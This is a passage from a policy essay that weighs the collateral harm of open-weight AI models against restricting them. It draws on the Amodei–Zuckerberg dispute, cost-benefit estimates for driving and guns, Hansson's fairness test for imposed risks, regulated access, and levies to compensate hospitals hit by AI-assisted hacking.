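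Amodei took a position between the two in a statement Anthropic published in July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. He instead wants to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

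Amodei was responding to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that compares open-weight models to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. He agreed with much of it but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His company, Anthropic, has two interests in this dispute. Like other companies with closed models, it stands to gain when governments scrutinise open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes. It would also be the injured party if Moonshot did copy Fable. The Next Web points out this second interest but adds that it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

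The two camps agree on a good deal. Anthropic's policy framework also calls for investment in resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan regard tests before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time. They disagree about what should happen when an open-weight model fails a test. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards and try again. If users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, requiring it to pass amounts to banning its release. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open-weight models safer, which would remove much of the disagreement.

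Amodei also accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too. It has less reason to cooperate on hacking, because Chinese state hackers are already using Artex with Chinese models to break into foreign ministries.

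## How much collateral harm is worth accepting?

Even good rules leave some collateral harm, so a society has to decide how much to accept. A large total isn't necessarily too much, because the benefits may be larger still. But even then, it may be unfair to impose the harm on the people who suffer it. Suppose a factory earns its owners $10 million a year and does $1 million of damage, all of it to one family's farm. The benefit is ten times the harm, but the family still has a good reason to object.

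### Do the benefits exceed the harm?

Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect, including deaths, into money and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes how the economist Thomas Schelling proposed to value a life. If a person would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in return for $400, the analyst values the life at 10,000 × $400, or $4 million. Leaving deaths out is worse than pricing them, though critics find pricing them disrespectful. In 1950 the RAND Corporation recommended a military strategy that would have killed so many American aircrew that the Air Force objected. RAND's analysts hadn't counted the crews, which amounted to valuing their lives at zero. A better objection to Schelling's figure is that it comes from risks people agree to take for money, while pedestrians neither agree to the risk from passing cars nor are paid for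 it.

*Automobile Externalities and Policies* (Parry, Walls and Harrington, 2006) estimated what one more mile of driving in the United States costs everyone except the driver.

| External cost of one more mile | Cents |
|---|---|
| Congestion | 5.0 |
| Accidents | 3.0 |
| Local pollution | 2.0 |
| Dependence on oil | 0.6 |
| Climate change | 0.3 |
| Total | 10.9 |

These are rough central estimates. Estimates in the studies behind the accident figure ranged from 2 to 7 cents, and the studies often assumed an extra driver doesn't make other drivers more likely to get hurt, so 3 cents may be too low. The climate figure depends heavily on how much weight is given to harm to future people. The Stern Review, a British government report from 2006, put the damage from a ton of carbon at $311, which would raise the climate cost to about 3.5 cents a mile. According to the economist William Nordhaus,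 that estimate was high mainly because the review discounted harm in the distant future much less than earlier studies had.

At 10.9 cents a mile, an average American vehicle covering 10,600 miles a year costs other people about $1,150, in the prices of the time. Many owners would pay that much rather than give up the car, so for them owning one does more good than harm. The same isn't true of every trip they take. Suppose someone drives two miles to buy a newspaper, and the trip is worth 10 cents more to them than the petrol and time it takes. It costs other people about 22 cents, so it does more harm than good, even though the car is well worth having. The total benefit of cars matters when deciding whether to have cars at all, but hardly any government has to decide that. Governments do have to set fuel taxes and parking rules, and those depend on the benefit of one more mile.

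Most decisions about AI are also about a little more or a little less. Zuckerberg lists tutors for everyone, new medicines and tools for starting a business among the benefits of widely shared superintelligence. People could get most of these from a model that refused to attack strangers' computers. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year to its users, and lifting its block on hacking requests would be worth another $50 million to honest security testers but cause $200 million of damage. Users get the $10 billion either way, so it has no bearing on whether to lift the block. An open-weight release is harder to judge, since users can remove the block themselves. Its developer has to weigh the $200 million against the $50 million plus any other benefits that only an open model would bring, such as privacy or lower prices.

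Adding up expected harm works best when there are many separate events. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many crashes, random variation largely cancels out, so compulsory belts will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. A one-time choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one is different. The first option has half the expected deaths, but nobody can know whether choosing it will lead to fewer actual deaths, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to prefer it just because its expected deaths are lower. A rare attack that shut down every hospital in a country would be more like that one-time choice than like road deaths.

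### Imposing a risk without consent

Hansson also describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman able to fix it, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying. Or the manager can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, so anyone minimising expected deaths would send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person. This objection would be much weaker if the repairman volunteered.

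That suggests a rule against imposing risks on people who haven't agreed to them, and Hansson starts from a moral right not to have others put one's health or property at risk. Taken strictly, however, that right would forbid many ordinary activities. Any resident could stop everyone else from driving in town, and the drivers could stop that resident from heating a house with coal. Exempting risks below some threshold doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that people who think stealing a penny violates someone's rights don't accept a minimum size for harms, so they have no obvious basis for a minimum probability either. A threshold would also allow small harms that add up, such as the exhaust from each car.

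Other philosophers have asked what people would agree to if they didn't know what their position in society would be. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average well-being. The two answers could easily conflict over a transport system that benefits most people but badly harms a few.

Hansson's own solution is a fair exchange of risks. You may drive near me because I may drive near you, and we both gain. People can also exchange different risks. Someone who breathes pollution from a factory whose products they never use might buy goods from another factory that pollutes somebody else's air. But an exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair, as in Hansson's example of a society where one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society.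 Hansson would therefore allow exposing someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

This leaves open what counts as the system. If it is all of modern technology, nearly everyone gains and almost any risk would pass the test, whereas pedestrians gain nothing if it is only pickups with tall bonnets. It seems best to apply the test to whatever a rule could change by itself, so that the benefits of ambulances don't excuse drunk driving. For the same reason, a cost-benefit analysis should assess one additional mile of driving.

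### A pedestrian, a gun owner's neighbour and a small hospital

Even pedestrians who never drive benefit a lot from motor vehicles, through buses, deliveries and ambulances. Motor traffic as a whole therefore has a good claim to pass both tests, but parts of it don't. Tall front ends, for example, put pedestrians in more danger and give them nothing in return. Most buyers would lose little if a rule required lower bonnets.

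Whether a gun's benefits justify the risk to the owner's neighbours depends on the owner. Cook and Ludwig estimated that each gun-owning household costs society $100 to $1,800 a year. A farmer who shoots pests or someone whose former partner has threatened to kill them may well value a gun at more than that, but someone with a forgotten pistol in a drawer probably doesn't.

The neighbour is also allowed to buy a gun, so the exchange of risks is formally equal. That right could become valuable if somebody threatened the neighbour, but it is worth little to a person who never wants a gun. Dean could reply that the neighbour is safer among armed people. Evidence for this would make the exchange much fairer, but studies of carrying laws suggest, if anything, the opposite. The neighbour could reasonably ask the owner to lock the gun up, which would be a small burden and make theft and accidents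 less likely.

Nobody defends a gang that attacks a small hospital with ransomware, but people disagree about whether to blame whoever made the gang's tools available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one down without checking that nobody is below. The gang is like the person who aims at someone, while a developer who releases a hacking tool without testing what strangers could do with it is closer to the person who doesn't check.

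The cost-benefit test is of limited use here because nobody has a credible figure for the damage AI hacking tools do. The fairness test is easier to apply. The hospital may use AI for paperwork or reading scans, but a model that refuses to attack anyone could do both. Wide access to hacking ability would let the hospital test its own systems cheaply, but this helps only if someone on the staff can fix what the tests find. The hospital could also get such tests from a security firm with approved access. If banks become safer while small hospitals become easier targets, the result resembles Hansson's two classes, and the hospital's patients had even less say than its managers. The exchange would be fairer if those who gain most from wide access paid to protect those who gain least.

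### How familiarity affects the answer

Americans put up with nearly 40,000 road deaths a year, but they would probably not accept as many from a new technology. In *Motonormativity*, Walker, Tapp and Davis tested whether people judge driving more leniently than other risks. In October 2016 the polling company YouGov put five statements to 2,157 British adults. A randomly chosen 1,053 saw statements about driving, and the other 1,104 saw the same statements with a word or two changed to make them about something else.

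In one pair, 75 percent agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the smoke, but only 17 percent agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes. In another, 65 percent of men and 55 percent of women agreed that risk is a natural part of driving and that drivers have to accept the possibility of serious injury. When the statement was about working, 38 percent of men and 25 percent of women agreed. Answers also differed in two more pairs, but not in the last, which was about whether a delivery driver or a chef may bend safety rules to keep a business profitable. Non-drivers answered most of the statements much as drivers did, though more of them objected to car fumes (31 percent, compared with 18 percent of drivers).

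Smoke gives bystanders nothing, whereas a car may be bringing them a nurse or a plumber, so someone who applied Hansson's test consistently could object to smoke and not to car fumes. Walker and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it nonsensical to judge the two differently. They also acknowledge that they chose statements they expected to show a difference. The pair of statements about driving and working is harder to dismiss, since most people need to work at least as much as they need to drive.

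Some harm is easy to tolerate because nobody can identify the victims. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. About 15 get the disease, five because of the chemical, but nobody can tell which five. If the chemical instead raised the rate of lung cancer from 10 percent to 10.5 percent, there would again be five extra cases, but researchers couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. Deaths from car exhaust and fraud committed years after a hacker stole the victim's records are hard to see for the same reason.

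Unfamiliarity could also distort judgements about AI, by leading people to judge a new risk more harshly than an old one of the same size. Public tolerance of road deaths is still poor evidence that people should tolerate similar harm from AI. Hansson distinguishes the risks people accept from those that are acceptable.

### What control could cost

Restrictions can do harm too. Zuckerberg thinks the greater danger is that a few companies or governments will control superintelligence. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. Similarly, a business that alone had superintelligence could outcompete all the others. He argues that history gives little reason to expect absolute power to be benevolent, and he thinks the most dangerous case is an AI company that trains powerful models and keeps them for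 itself. A company that pauses public releases for safety, as Anthropic did in November, moves towards that case if it keeps using the models internally.

The argument also applies to Meta, since billions of people may come to rely on agents that Meta runs. Zuckerberg accepts that he shouldn't decide alone how to release such models, and says Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve its safety criteria and review each release against them.

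Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, grants that concentrated AI power is terrifying. Competitors and courts can correct many mistakes, but the column objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that they can't correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack.

For harm on that scale, Bostrom describes constant surveillance of everyone, a remedy many people would find as frightening as the danger. Since punishment wouldn't deter everyone in the easy-nukes case, the state would have to stop attackers beforehand. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings as they came in, and officers would look at anything suspicious and could send police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140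 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1 percent of global output.

Bostrom himself warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and that intolerant majorities could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. He also thinks stabilising a vulnerable world may take strong global governance, and that a world government that fell under a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers, and he treats the case for such powers as only about as strong as the probability that the world is vulnerable. A government can respond to ordinary hacking losses by punishing the hackers afterwards, and it can survive if some get away.

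Another argument for central control is that defence may be impossible. Suppose advanced AI lets people make a cheap and devastating weapon that nobody can defend against. Giving everyone AI for protection would then fail, because each new owner might use the weapon. Some authority would have to take control before the technology spread, and because training keeps getting cheaper, it would need a lasting advantage over everyone else. In practice that might mean the American and Chinese governments. They could still let the public use AI for purposes such as medicine, with the dangerous abilities removed. An optimistic version of the argument adds that AI would create so much wealth that even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a good life, though the public would have no way to make them do so.

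All of this applies only if there is no defence against the weapon. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people had invented. Nielsen's deliberately implausible example is a way for anyone to cheaply create a large black hole on Earth. The only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. But people can defend against hacking by patching flaws, disconnecting machines and restoring files from backups, none of which requires a monopoly on AI.

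### Is there a stable middle?

Regulated access lies between releasing a technology to everyone and letting one authority control it. Governments treat many medicines this way. Several companies may make a drug and thousands of doctors can prescribe it, but the public can't buy it without a prescription. With AI, competing companies could sell models that refuse dangerous hacking requests, approved testers could use less restricted ones, and the public could get each new ability after a delay. No single organisation would have a monopoly, and the system wouldn't require constant surveillance of everyone.

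This arrangement could still prove too restrictive or too weak. Keeping an ability from the public permanently would require the ever-wider monitoring that Toner warns about, which would bring us closer to Bostrom's tags. Without such monitoring, open-weight models would probably end the delay within months.

Even a short delay in public release can concentrate a lot of power if progress is fast. Suppose the abilities of the best models, on some useful measure, double every six months, and the public gets each model six months after approved users do. Approved users then have models twice as capable as everyone else's. If abilities start to double every two months, the same delay makes their models eight times as capable. To keep the gap constant, regulators would have to shorten the delay as progress accelerated, which is also when they would most want extra time for testing.

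The people who control access may also be reluctant to give up that control. Companies can charge more for something scarce, and officials are more likely to be blamed for an attack than for a useful tool that arrived late. An expiry date on each restriction would help, because someone would have to justify extending it. Testers should also be able to apply to more than one company and appeal against a refusal. With rules like these, regulated access could probably last as a way to gain a few months at a time, but it is unlikely to keep hacking ability scarce for decades.

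### Making someone pay

Hansson holds that people keep their right not to be exposed to a risk even when there is good reason to override it. One way to respect that right is to make users or makers pay, which can compensate victims and may also discourage the harm.

A tax discourages harm best when it falls on whatever causes the harm. A petrol tax is an imprecise way to prevent crashes, because people can avoid some of it by buying a more efficient car and driving just as far. Parry and colleagues assumed that only 40 percent of the fall in petrol use would come from less driving. Because of this, they calculated that the best tax was $1.11 a gallon, although driving did about $2.28 of harm per gallon and the actual tax averaged 40 cents.

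Insurance priced by the mile would target accidents better than either a petrol tax or an ordinary policy, whose price depends only weakly on distance. Parry and colleagues cite an average charge of about 6 cents a mile, with riskier drivers paying more. People who drive little would save money by switching, which would raise premiums for those who kept the old policies and lead more of them to switch. Parry's *Comparing Alternative Policies to Reduce Traffic Accidents* found that accident costs varied substantially with a driver's age but only moderately with the type of vehicle. White's results suggest that the vehicle matters more than Parry found, so insurers should probably base their charges on both age and vehicle type.

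Gun insurance has a more basic problem because insurers generally won't cover crimes that customers commit on purpose, and deliberate shootings cause nearly all the collateral harm from guns. San Jose, California, has required most gun owners to have liability insurance since 2023, but only for accidents.

AI has no good equivalent of miles driven, because heavy use isn't a sign of danger. Even a 100 percent tax on tokens would have added only about $140 to the cost of the Vapor Panda break-in described earlier, while a company checking its own code might pay far more in tax. The tax could raise money, but it would hardly deter attackers, some of whom use stolen accounts.

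A compensation fund can help victims when nobody can find the culprit. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. Motor insurers finance it through a levy, which their customers ultimately pay. A levy on AI companies could finance a similar fund for victims of hacking. At $1 per user per year, a billion users would raise $1 billion a year, enough to give 200 small hospitals $5 million each to rebuild their systems.

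The fund shouldn't pay ransoms, since that would encourage more attacks. The fund might also make hospitals less careful unless it required basic precautions such as backups. Because many claims could arrive at once, it would need either a cap on payments or a government guarantee. A developer who gives a model away may have no revenue to tax, but the companies that rent out computers to run it have revenue. If every AI company paid the same rate, the levy would give none of them a reason to improve its safeguards, so the rate could depend on how easily testers can get a company's models to help with an attack.

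Some of the money might do more good if it were spent before an attack rather than after it. Suppose spending $100,000 a year on backups and monitoring cuts a hospital's yearly chance of an attack costing $5 million from 4 percent to 1 percent. Its expected losses fall by $150,000 a year, and fewer patients have their operations cancelled, a harm that later payments can't undo.
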